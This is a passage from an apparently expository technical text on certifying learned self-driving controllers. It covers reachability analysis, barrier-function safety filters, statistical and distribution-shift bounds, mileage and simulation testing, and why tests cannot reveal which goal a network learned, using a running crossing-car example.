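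Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works from the failures instead. Let l(x) be the distance between state x and the nearest failure, negative if x is itself a failure. The value of a state is then

V(x) = the largest value, over all possible commands, of the smallest l reached along the way.

Some way of driving keeps the car safe from state x onward if and only if V(x) ≥ 0. The states that meet this condition therefore form the largest safe set, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*.

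The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. A simple car model has five: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. A grid with 100 values for each has 10¹⁰ points, and with ten quantities it would have 10²⁰. Engineers can train a network to approximate V, but nothing guarantees that the approximation is correct.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

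A control barrier function makes a smaller demand. The engineer chooses a function h that is at least 0 in the states that count as safe and negative elsewhere. It qualifies as a barrier if, in every relevant state x, there is a command u that satisfies

∇h(x) · f(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ 0.

Here f(x, u) describes how the state changes under command u, so the first term is the rate at which h changes. The constant γ is positive. The inequality allows h to fall quickly when it is large, far from danger, but not to fall at all when it is 0, at the edge of the safe set. A car that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the inequality stays in the set.

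Take a car traveling at speed v toward a pedestrian d meters ahead, with a maximum braking rate of a. It needs v²/(2a) meters to stop, so a natural barrier is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance left over. If u is the car's acceleration, h changes at the rate −v − vu/a, and the inequality becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

At 10 meters per second, with a = 5 meters per second squared and γ = 1 per second, the car needs 10 meters to stop. At 20 meters from the pedestrian it must not speed up. At 15 meters it must brake at 2.5 meters per second squared or harder, and at 10 meters it must brake fully.

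A safety filter enforces this limit by checking each command from the learned controller and replacing any that breaks the inequality with the closest command that satisfies it. If the crossing car's controller commands a constant speed at 15 meters, the filter brakes at 2.5 instead. Wang and colleagues also describe a cruder design, which lets the controller run until the car reaches the edge of the safe set and then switches to a fallback. This interferes less often but can make the car jerk as control switches back and forth.

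The calculation does not depend on the controller's goal. The filter stops the car whether the controller is pursuing a proxy goal, has missed a cue or has a software bug. This helps certification because a reviewer can approve the filter without establishing which goal the network has learned. Guarantees for learned controllers often have to come from added components like this filter. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of methods, and lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the system.

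The filter protects only against hazards that somebody wrote into h. The barrier above prevents the car from hitting a person in its path. A pedestrian waiting at the curb is not in its path, so the filter lets the car drive past without yielding. Nobody gets hurt, but the car has broken traffic law. Engineers could add a rule that treats a waiting pedestrian as an obstacle, but they would also need rules for unmarked crossings, school buses and every other case where the car should do more than avoid a collision.

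The filter also needs correct readings. The crossing car detects pedestrians well, so a filter that uses its detections would work. An end-to-end network may not output a list of pedestrians, and the car would then need a separate detector, which would have its own failures.

A shift in the vehicle's response can also make the filter fail. On ice, where the car brakes at only 2 meters per second squared, it needs 25 meters to stop from the same speed. The filter still assumes 5 meters per second squared, so it permits the car to accelerate at that distance. A robust barrier function replaces the 0 on the right of the inequality with ‖∇h(x)‖r, where r is a limit on the error in the model of the car. This restores the guarantee if r is large enough, but choosing r requires knowing how large the error can be.

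Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, give the example of a hidden child who emerges from behind a bus too late for the car to stop. They also show why recordings of human drivers can make such a scene look safer than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 stopped bus in 100 hides a child. Human drivers often notice a clue that the recording lacks, so 95% slow down when a child is there and 95% keep their speed when there is none. Among the recorded drivers who kept their speed, only about 1 in 1,900 passed a hidden child. A controller that lacks the clue and always keeps its speed would pass one at 1 bus in 100, about 19 times as often, even though the streets are the same and the recordings are accurate.

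Jing and Nakahira correct for this with methods from causal inference and then limit the long-run probability of an accident. Their guarantee assumes that, given what the car can currently observe, the hidden factor does not depend on its own past. A child who stands behind the bus for several seconds seems to violate this assumption.

### Certificates that hold with high probability

Statistical certificates use a sample of drives to bound what will happen on further drives, with a stated probability that the bound is wrong. They do not require a complete model of the world.

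Conformal prediction gives the simplest guarantee. The engineer gives each of n calibration drives a score, such as the largest error that the model of the car made during the drive. To get a limit that covers a new drive with probability at least 1 − α, the engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 drives and α = 0.05, the limit is the 95th-lowest score. If the new drive comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it is within the limit at least 95% of the time. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 drives, and with exactly 999 the limit is the highest score.

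"From the same source" means precisely that the drives are exchangeable, so reordering the 100 drives must not change their joint probability. Calibration drives on avenues and a new drive on a quiet street are not exchangeable. The guarantee then no longer holds, usually with no sign of this in the numbers.

The certificate can also cause the shift. An engineer might use conformal prediction to set the margin r in a robust barrier function, but a new margin changes how the car drives, and hence the errors that the margin has to cover. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where this approach fails. The model has the effect of the command backwards, so a command that should move the system away from danger moves it closer. The policy used for calibration stays safe because it only gives commands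 that happen to move the system to safety. A filter that relies on the model then pushes the wrong way, and a larger margin makes it push harder. The paper's remedy is to change the policy in small steps, limit how much the model error may grow at each step, and recalibrate between steps.

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrate when a learned filter should take over. They acknowledge that the resulting switches can violate exchangeability, so they then freeze the combined controller and recalibrate it on complete drives. This deals with the shift that the controller causes, but the starting points of those drives must be a sample from the deployment distribution, which a manufacturer that has only driven on avenues does not have.

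PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a controller drawn at random from a distribution Q that training produces. Before looking at the data, the engineer fixes a prior distribution P over controllers. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n test situations,

average true loss ≤ average measured loss + √( 2σ² (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

The term KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved the distribution away from P, and σ measures how much the loss varies. For losses between 0 and 1, σ² is at most 1/4. With 1,000 encounters and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.07 even if training did not move the distribution. If KL(Q‖P) is 50, it is about 0.17. With a measured failure rate of 0.1%, the bound would then certify only that the true rate is below about 17%, even with no distribution shift. For a finished controller, counting failures on fresh drives gives a much tighter limit. PAC-Bayes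 is more useful when the same data must be used for both training and certification.

### How much a shift can add to the failure rate

All these certificates limit the failure rate under the distribution that supplied the data. A simple argument extends them to another distribution. Let D be the test distribution, D′ the deployment distribution and f(s) the chance of failure in situation s. Then

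F(D′) − F(D) = Σ [D′(s) − D(s)] × f(s).

Situations that have become rarer add nothing to this sum or reduce it. A situation that has become more common adds at most D′(s) − D(s), because f(s) cannot exceed 1. The failure rate can therefore rise by no more than the sum of all the increases. That sum is the total variation distance, TV(D, D′), and it also equals half of Σ |D′(s) − D(s)|, since the increases and decreases balance. So

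F(D′) ≤ F(D) + TV(D, D′).

The same steps work for any loss between 0 and 1.

In the crossing example, the share of encounters with a pedestrian and no stopped car rises from 0.001 to 0.2. If only this mix changes, the total variation distance is 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.199. The failure rate in use is then at most 0.001 + 0.199 = 0.2. This bound equals the car's actual failure rate because the car always fails in the encounters that became more common and never in the others.

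Someone who knew about the mix could have predicted the danger from the test log, without any theory of what the network had learned. The bound does not distinguish between the two kinds of failure, because it would also be 20% if the car missed every pedestrian on quiet streets due to poor lighting.

The result depends heavily on how the engineer describes a situation. Suppose the engineer sorts encounters only by whether the pedestrian is walking, waiting or running, and the share of each is the same on avenues and quiet streets. The distance between the two distributions is then 0, so the predicted failure rate in use is still 0.1%. This prediction is wrong because the derivation assumes that f(s) is the same in testing and in use, but the chance of failure in encounters with walking pedestrians rises steeply once the stopped cars disappear.

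A very detailed description fails in the opposite way. If s includes the exact street, no situation from the quiet streets occurred in testing. The total variation distance is then 1, and the bound on the failure rate is 1.001, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 1.

### Measuring the distance between situations

Total variation treats any two different situations as equally different. The Wasserstein distance takes similarity into account. Picture the test distribution as a pile of earth, with more earth where situations are more common, and suppose somebody has to reshape it into the deployment distribution. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance that the earth has to travel. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance, moving a situation by some distance changes its loss by at most L times as much, and averaging over the whole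 pile gives

average loss in use ≤ average loss in testing + L × W.

Two streets that differ only in the color of their houses are now close together, although a detailed total variation distance would be 1.

This does not lower the limit for the crossing car. Suppose the distance between a crossing with a stopped car and one without is 1. The car goes from never failing to always failing over that distance, so L is 1, W is 0.199, and the limit is 20% again. If the engineer measures distance in pixels and a stopped car changes few of them, the distance might be 0.01. Then W shrinks to 0.00199, but L grows to 100, so the limit stays at 20%. An engineer who saw only the small W would conclude that the shift was harmless.

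*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) builds the Wasserstein penalty into a PAC-Bayes bound. The engineer chooses a radius ρ, and the certificate covers every deployment distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the original. The bound is the measured loss, plus the average of L(K)ρ over controllers K drawn from Q, plus the usual PAC-Bayes term. Herceg and Antunes note that earlier robust versions added the same penalty for every controller, as the total variation bound does. Here the penalty is smaller for a controller that reacts less sharply to disturbances, so training can aim for a controller that gets a better certificate. The loss also no longer needs an upper limit.

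The general theorem holds for any controller whose L(K) can be calculated. Herceg and Antunes calculate it for a linear controller in a linear system, where the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state, the command and a random disturbance. L(K) is then the largest factor by which the closed loop can amplify a disturbance, which is routine to calculate. No comparable formula exists for a camera-based network in traffic. Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives an upper bound, but if ten layers can each double a difference, that bound is 1,024, and the network's actual amplification may be far smaller.

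Their example is a system with two state variables that runs for ten steps. Under a shifted distribution, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound failed at every sample size they tried, but the robust bound held. This confirms the mathematics but is not evidence that ρ was realistic, because the researchers chose a test shift within the certified radius.

The robust limit is also loose. The disturbances have 22 components with a standard deviation of 0.02 each, so a typical disturbance is about 0.02 × √22 ≈ 0.094 long. The average loss cannot exceed L times that length. With ρ = 0.08, the penalty is 0.08L, so protecting against a shift roughly the size of a typical disturbance adds at least 85% of the average loss to the limit, even for this small linear system.

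### Who supplies the size of the shift

Robust certificates still depend on an assumption about distribution shift, stated as a number, ρ or TV, that somebody has to supply. Stating the number helps because a reviewer can question it more easily than an unstated assumption that nothing will change. But Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that control and verification methods based on such sets of distributions need exact knowledge of the set. A related kind of conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration drives that resemble deployment. This requires the ratio of each drive's probability in deployment to its probability in calibration, which engineers can only estimate.

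The most ambitious approach makes the controller itself keep the shift small. L1-DRAC, developed by Gahlawat and colleagues, adds a fast correction to the commands so that the actual distribution of the vehicle's states stays within a Wasserstein radius of the planned one. That radius is calculated from the design instead of guessed. The older technique behind L1-DRAC has flown on a NASA test aircraft and a Learjet. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) pairs L1-DRAC with a training method that reduces the shift caused by a cloned controller's own errors.

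This handles worn tires, heavy loads and gusts of wind well, because they change how the vehicle responds. It cannot help with the crossing, because correcting the steering or brakes does not change how often other cars stop for pedestrians. That depends on how people drive where the manufacturer sells the car.

For shifts of this kind, the number has to be guessed or estimated from data. A manufacturer could use the total variation bound in reverse to set an operating limit. If the target is a failure rate below 1% and the tests show 0.1%, the mix of encounters may shift by at most 0.009. The car could then operate only where fewer than 1 encounter in 100 involves a pedestrian but no stopped car. A reviewer could check that condition street by street, but only if someone had thought to include stopped cars in it.

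Measuring the mix of encounters on the quiet streets would require a representative sample. But a manufacturer that can send the car there to collect one can also watch whether the car stops. It would fail to stop in about 20 of 100 encounters, so the manufacturer could see that something was wrong without the bound.

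## Road miles and simulated searches for failures

The most direct evidence comes from driving the car in real traffic and counting its failures. If the drives take place where people will use the car, testers don't need a formula for what a pedestrian looks like or an estimate of how far conditions have shifted. But the worst failures are rare, so testers have to drive a very long way to learn anything about them.

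### The failure-free mileage

Suppose a car fails with probability r on each mile, independently of every other mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a rate of r or higher with 95% confidence needs that chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r.

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r. "95% confidence" here means that a car with a failure rate of r or higher would pass the test at most 1 time in 20. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below r.

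In their 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to the death rate on US roads. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so an automated car would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, to show that it is no worse. The same fleet could drive either distance within about two months.

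These figures assume a perfect record. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone, and that some uncertainty will remain even when they add other methods.

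The invented crossing car fails often enough that testing it would not take many miles. To show a failure rate below 1%, it would have to handle about 300 crossing encounters in a row correctly. It would soon fail on the quiet streets, but on the avenues it would have a 74% chance of getting through all 300. The resulting claim would be true of the avenues, but nothing in the calculation would show that it is false elsewhere.

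### One rate for every mile

The derivation uses the same factor, 1 − r, for every mile. If the rate varies from mile to mile, the chance of a clean record is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ), which for small rates depends only on their sum. A clean record therefore bounds the average rate over the miles the car drove, with the software it had at the time. Retraining the network or driving in a new city changes the rate.

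Companies update their cars during road testing, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer one argument for still treating the failure rate as constant. If a simple safety subsystem without machine learning catches most dangerous errors, it may keep the car's overall failure rate low and steady while the network changes. They call this a first approximation because each update also changes the errors the subsystem has to catch.

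The idealized calculation can still rule out some claims. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list by a researcher who worked on the 2020 paper, recommends checking whether a claim would hold even if nothing changed and every past mile were relevant. A claim that fails this check is certainly too optimistic.

### Prior knowledge and the worst case

The RAND formula uses no information about a car except its mileage, but Bayesian inference can include whatever else is known. The assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new kind of car, and when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior.

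Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend, requires only that the assessor state a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering target ε, perhaps because independent reviewers have verified the safety subsystem. The method then uses the least favorable prior consistent with that statement.

For a clean record, the least favorable prior is easy to find. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is below p, where p is higher than ε. A good car looks least convincing if its rate is exactly ε, since it is then as likely as a good car can be to fail the test. A bad car is hardest to catch if its rate is only just above p. So the prior puts θ on the first value and 1 − θ on the second, and after n clean miles

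confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Reaching 95% takes n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε) miles.

With p at the human death rate and ε a hundred times lower, a confidence of θ = 0.9 gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, while θ = 0.1 gives 476 million. In the first case, the assessor was already 90% sure before the car had driven a mile, and the driving only raises this to 95%. At θ = 0.95 the formula requires no driving. When θ is this high, most of the safety argument depends on whatever justified it. The method also requires much more driving than RAND's calculation once people have died. After 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers, compared with RAND's figure of about 5 billion.

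Zhao and colleagues also relax the assumption that nothing changes. The assessor adds a confidence φ that a new software version, or the same car in a new city, is no more dangerous than before. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If φ is 1, the new version can be credited with all of those miles. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own to support the same claim. If φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the least favorable prior gives a 20% chance that the old version almost never fails and the new one is slightly too dangerous. The old version's clean record fits that possibility perfectly, so only miles driven by the new version can provide evidence against it.

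This makes an assumption about distribution shift visible but doesn't test it. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, correctly, that the crossing car fails in at most 0.1% of encounters on the avenues. The assessor is also 99% confident that quiet streets are no harder, because their traffic is slower and lighter. If the formula is applied to encounters instead of miles, it requires 115 clean encounters on the avenues, and no testing on quiet streets, to conclude with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1% of encounters on quiet streets. The car has an 89% chance of producing that record. Every step is conservative except the belief that quiet streets are no harder, and the car actually fails in 20% of encounters on them.

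Missing detail in the records can cause a similar error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows or overrides the car's planned path. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but many logs record only that it failed. The paper shows that even assessors who try to interpret such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Recording the type of failure takes work because, when the monitor brakes, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. For the crossing car, the missing detail would be whether another car had stopped.

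### Staging rare situations and correcting for it

Simulation lets testers stage a rare situation as often as they like, and the industry mostly prefers this scenario-based testing to accumulating road miles. But in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that scenario-based testing has no accepted rule for when to stop and no accepted way to calculate the remaining risk. Finding many faults is not enough, because some cause failures far more often than others. They cite an older study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each show up about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of those might help less than fixing one that shows up every five years. Using their own models, they also show that neither scenario testing nor mileage testing is always better.

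To turn staged results into a failure rate, the tester has to know how much more often each situation occurred in the test than it does on the road. Importance sampling makes the correction. Let q(s) be how often the tester stages situation s. With its natural frequency D(s) and failure chance f(s) as before,

F(D) = Σ D(s) × f(s) = Σ q(s) × f(s) × D(s)/q(s).

The tester draws n situations from q, gives each failure the weight D(s)/q(s), adds up the weights and divides by n.

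On the avenues, 1 encounter in 1,000 has a pedestrian and no stopped car, and the crossing car fails in these encounters. The tester raises their share to one half in the simulator. About 50 of 100 simulated encounters are then failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.1%, which is correct. Estimating this rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes roughly 30 simulated encounters instead of 30,000 ordinary ones.

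The tester can also use the same simulations to estimate the failure rate on the quiet streets. With D(s) = 0.2 for these encounters, each failure has a weight of 0.4, and the estimate becomes 50 × 0.4/100 = 20%. The tester only needs to know how often such encounters occur where the car will operate.

The method requires q(s) to be above zero wherever a failure can occur in natural traffic. If the simulator never produces a pedestrian without a stopped car, the estimated failure rate is zero. Every repeated run will also give zero, so the calculated margin of error is zero too.

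### Traffic trained to be dangerous

A whole drive is harder to reweight than a single encounter. For a whole drive, a "situation" is everything the surrounding vehicles do over hundreds of time steps, and its weight is the product of one ratio per step. If the tester changes the traffic at every step, these products vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues deal with this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by changing very little of the simulated traffic. Nearly all simulated vehicles follow driving behavior modeled on real traffic data. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the single most threatening vehicle makes a hostile maneuver, such as cutting in. The network's training reward is zero unless there is a crash. Crashes earn a negative reward, with a larger penalty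 for those that carry large weights, which make the estimate unreliable.

Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled with this kind of task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. The researchers therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is what "dense" refers to. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on the full data did not.

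On a simulated two-lane highway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate of the tested car from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per 400-meter test. After weighting, the results matched those from natural simulated traffic and reached the chosen precision after about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100. Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln sedan, running open-source driving software, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where natural traffic would have required an estimated 25 million and 21 million, and the often-quoted speed-up of 100,000 comes from this comparison.

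The speed-up is real, but "unbiased" in this study means that the estimate agrees with the model of natural traffic, which may itself differ from actual traffic. The study also varied only the road layout and the surrounding vehicles, two of the six layers in a standard description of driving scenarios. It included no hostile pedestrians or changes in weather, although Feng and colleagues say that more data would make it possible to add them. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), from the research center that helped fund the work, describes sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record pedestrians as well as cars. A traffic model built on such data would represent quiet crossings only if some of the sensors were placed at them.

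### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way a system can fail, rather than estimating its failure rate. In the method Lee (2018) describes in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a reinforcement learner controls the simulated surroundings and tries to cause a failure through steps that are as likely as possible. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the learner can maximize the sum of their logarithms. The learner doesn't need access to the system's internals, so the method suits large neural networks. Lee used it to find likely near-collisions in simulations of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

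For the crossing car, suppose the probability of a pedestrian without a stopped car is 0.001 and that of a child sprinting out from behind a van is 0.000001. The natural logarithms are −6.9 and −13.8. If the car fails in both situations, the search should settle on the more likely one, the ordinary pedestrian, which is the more useful discovery.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning reached more probable failures than an older tree-search technique, and reached them more efficiently. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tends to produce crashes no driver could have avoided and to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found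 a wider range of failures.

Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. When updating its software, a manufacturer could use this version to search for situations that the old network handled and the retrained one does not, instead of repeating a fixed set of tests that both may pass.

### Learned traffic and generated scenes

All these methods depend on simulated road users behaving plausibly. Replaying a recording is the simplest way to get realistic traffic, but recorded drivers can't react when the tested car does something new. Simulators therefore increasingly use learned models, which imitate recorded road users or learn by trial and error. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 29 modelled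 how other road users behave, including one that learned reactive traffic from driving logs. Another 41 generated or altered sensor images and scene content, most often with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or a set of trajectories in many small steps. Fifty studies aimed for realistic traffic, but only 12 aimed for realistic pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

Like an image generator trained on the avenues, a traffic model learned there will almost never produce a pedestrian without a stopped car. A test engineer could remove the other cars by hand, but the model would then have to predict what a pedestrian does when a car fails to yield, and nearly every recorded pedestrian crossed in front of stopped cars. The model would be partly guessing whether the simulated person steps back or walks on, which can determine whether the log shows a collision.

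Scenes designed by people, such as the altered routes and the 100 hazard scenes in the two benchmarks described earlier, avoid some of this dependence. But they include only the situations their designers thought of.

### How simulated failures compare with real ones

A simulator can hide failures that occur in reality, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call false confidence, or report failures that don't occur in reality, which they call false alarms. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) found both in the same pair of systems, an end-to-end driver that used a camera and a modular one that used depth readings. The systems drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy.

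They also tried two intermediate setups. In the vehicle-in-the-loop setup, the real car moved but its driving software received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software received the car's real sensor data with simulated objects inserted. The table gives the number of failed runs in the three cases where the results of pure simulation differed from reality.

| Driver and course | Real | Simulated | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
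|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On an easier course, both drivers succeeded every time in all four setups. The modular driver also handled the unfamiliar room without a failure wherever the researchers tested it. The gap was therefore zero in these tests, but it was as large as possible in two of the three cases above.

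The cause was probably sensing, because the modular driver passed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation when the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles. The simulated car also traveled about 30% too far under the same throttle commands, but this affected the outcome less. The end-to-end driver had learned from real camera images, so the simulator's images were a distribution shift, and its five simulated failures may be due more to those images than to its driving.

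These are small numbers from a model car. If the modular driver's true failure rates had been equal in both settings, a split as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would occur about 8% of the time. The experiment shows that verdicts can reverse, but not how often they do with full-size cars and industrial simulators.

Earlier work with a real small-scale vehicle reached a similar conclusion. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) found that a network's steering predictions carried over between virtual and real images, but the resulting driving behavior did not always carry over. Deliberately corrupted images caused failures much more easily in simulation, and those failures did not correlate with real-world failures. A search that manipulates simulated images could therefore return a long list of problems that engineers can't reproduce on the road.

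The wider literature gives no single figure for the gap between simulation and reality. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues found that 132 of the 235 studies they reviewed made a direct or matched comparison of the two. Only 61 reported measurements from more than one group, such as sensor accuracy, vehicle dynamics, driving behavior and safety outcomes. The researchers warn that reducing a visible difference does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would lead to the same verdict.

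Let δ be the share of real encounters in which the car fails but its simulated copy does not. The real failure rate can then be as high as the simulated rate plus δ. By the mileage formula, showing with 95% confidence that δ is below a given bound takes about 3 divided by that bound in randomly chosen matched encounters, none with such a mismatch. Ruling out a hidden rate of 1 in 100 million would therefore take about 300 million real encounters, which would eliminate the saving from simulation. Manufacturers can do better only by adding assumptions, for example that a sensor model that is accurate in ordinary scenes is also accurate in dangerous ones. Approval rules call for evidence of a simulator's credibility, and that evidence has to support assumptions of this kind.

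Simulation is more reliable for comparison than for prediction. Gerstenecker and colleagues defend their paired routes on this basis, arguing that the pairs can show whether a controller relies on an unreliable pattern, whatever the failure rate on real streets.

### What the score leaves out

A search looks for scenarios that raise its score. If the score counts collisions, and the simulated pedestrians step back when a car doesn't slow down, the crossing car can drive past hundreds of them without a failure being counted. The search then has to generate pedestrians who keep walking, and most of the scenarios it generates may involve people who jump out too late for any car to stop. A score that counted every failure to yield would expose the fault the first time the car didn't stop for a pedestrian at a crossing. But as with the safety filter, somebody has to write each such rule.

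What the search is allowed to vary matters at least as much. An engineer might let it control the pedestrian's speed, clothing and starting point, as well as the weather and the light, while a script makes the other cars obey the law and stop. The search could then run for a billion encounters without finding the fault, because every encounter has a stopped car in it.

With a suitable score and suitable controls, a search could find the crossing car's failures within minutes and give engineers a list of encounters in which the car drove past a pedestrian in plain view. That would be enough to withhold approval, but the engineers would still have to work out the proxy themselves. If the search had varied the light and the pedestrian's clothing at the same time, many of the failures would also involve dusk or dark coats, and an engineer could reasonably blame the pedestrian detector. All the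 encounters would lack a stopped car, but that is easy to overlook in a list of what each scene contained.

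## Why test behavior leaves the learned goal open

Test results show engineers only what a controller did in the situations it was tested in. Several different goals can lead to the same actions in all of those situations, in which case the scores give no evidence for one of those goals over another.

Suppose controllers A and B choose each action with the same probability in every situation that the tests can reach. Both start a drive in the same situation and act alike, so each possible next situation has the same probability under A as under B. The tests can reach that situation too, so the same reasoning applies at every step until the drive ends. A and B are therefore equally likely to produce any given record of a drive. Testers calculate scores from these records, so A and B have the same chance of every score, even if they would act differently in situations the tests can't reach.

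If the intended goal and a proxy goal produce the same behavior in testing, more tests of the same kind do not help distinguish them, whether the score counts collisions, near misses or failures to yield. Only a new situation, or evidence from inside the network, could show which goal the controller learned.

Suppose controller A stops for pedestrians and controller B stops where other cars have stopped. If every tested crossing has both a pedestrian and a stopped car, or neither, A and B behave identically in the tests. Training has the same problem because it also selects a controller by its score. Shah and colleagues describe how two settings of a network's weights can both do well in training but behave differently later. Which one training produces depends on which solutions the network and training method make more likely, and on chance, such as the random initial weights. A manufacturer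 could in principle train the same network twice on the same recordings and get A once and B once.

### Many rewards fit the same driving

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer a reward from the behavior of an agent that maximizes it. They usually apply it to human experts, but a certifier could apply the same mathematics to a controller.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. They assume a known environment with a list of states, a list of actions and the probability of each next state. A discount factor γ, just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result: policy π is optimal for reward R if and only if, for every action a,

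(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of the next state under the policy and under action a. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state under the policy. The inequality means that taking action a once and then returning to the policy never increases this total. A reward of 0 everywhere always satisfies it, because every action is then equally good. If two rewards satisfy it, so does any mixture of them. As a rule of thumb for picking a candidate, Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that favors the observed policy most strongly over its alternatives.

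Suppose the crossing car's reward falls by w_p if it drives past a pedestrian, by w_c if it drives past a stopped car, and by 0.1 for the delay if it stops. On an avenue where pedestrians and stopped cars always occur together, stopping is at least as good as driving on when w_p + w_c ≥ 0.1. An observer who sees the car stop every time can infer only that this inequality holds. It holds for the intended goal (w_p = 1, w_c = 0), the proxy (w_p = 0, w_c = 1), and every split between them.

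*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves a general version of this.

The theorem in this 2026 paper shows that what an observer can learn depends on how the drives possible in an environment differ. On the avenue, deciding to stop changes both penalties together, so only their sum affects behavior, and an observer can't determine each penalty separately even with unlimited data.

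One test with a pedestrian and no stopped car constrains w_p separately. If the tested car stops, w_p is at least 0.1. If it drives on, w_p is at most 0.1, which rules out the intended goal. The choice of test environment can therefore matter more than the number of tests.

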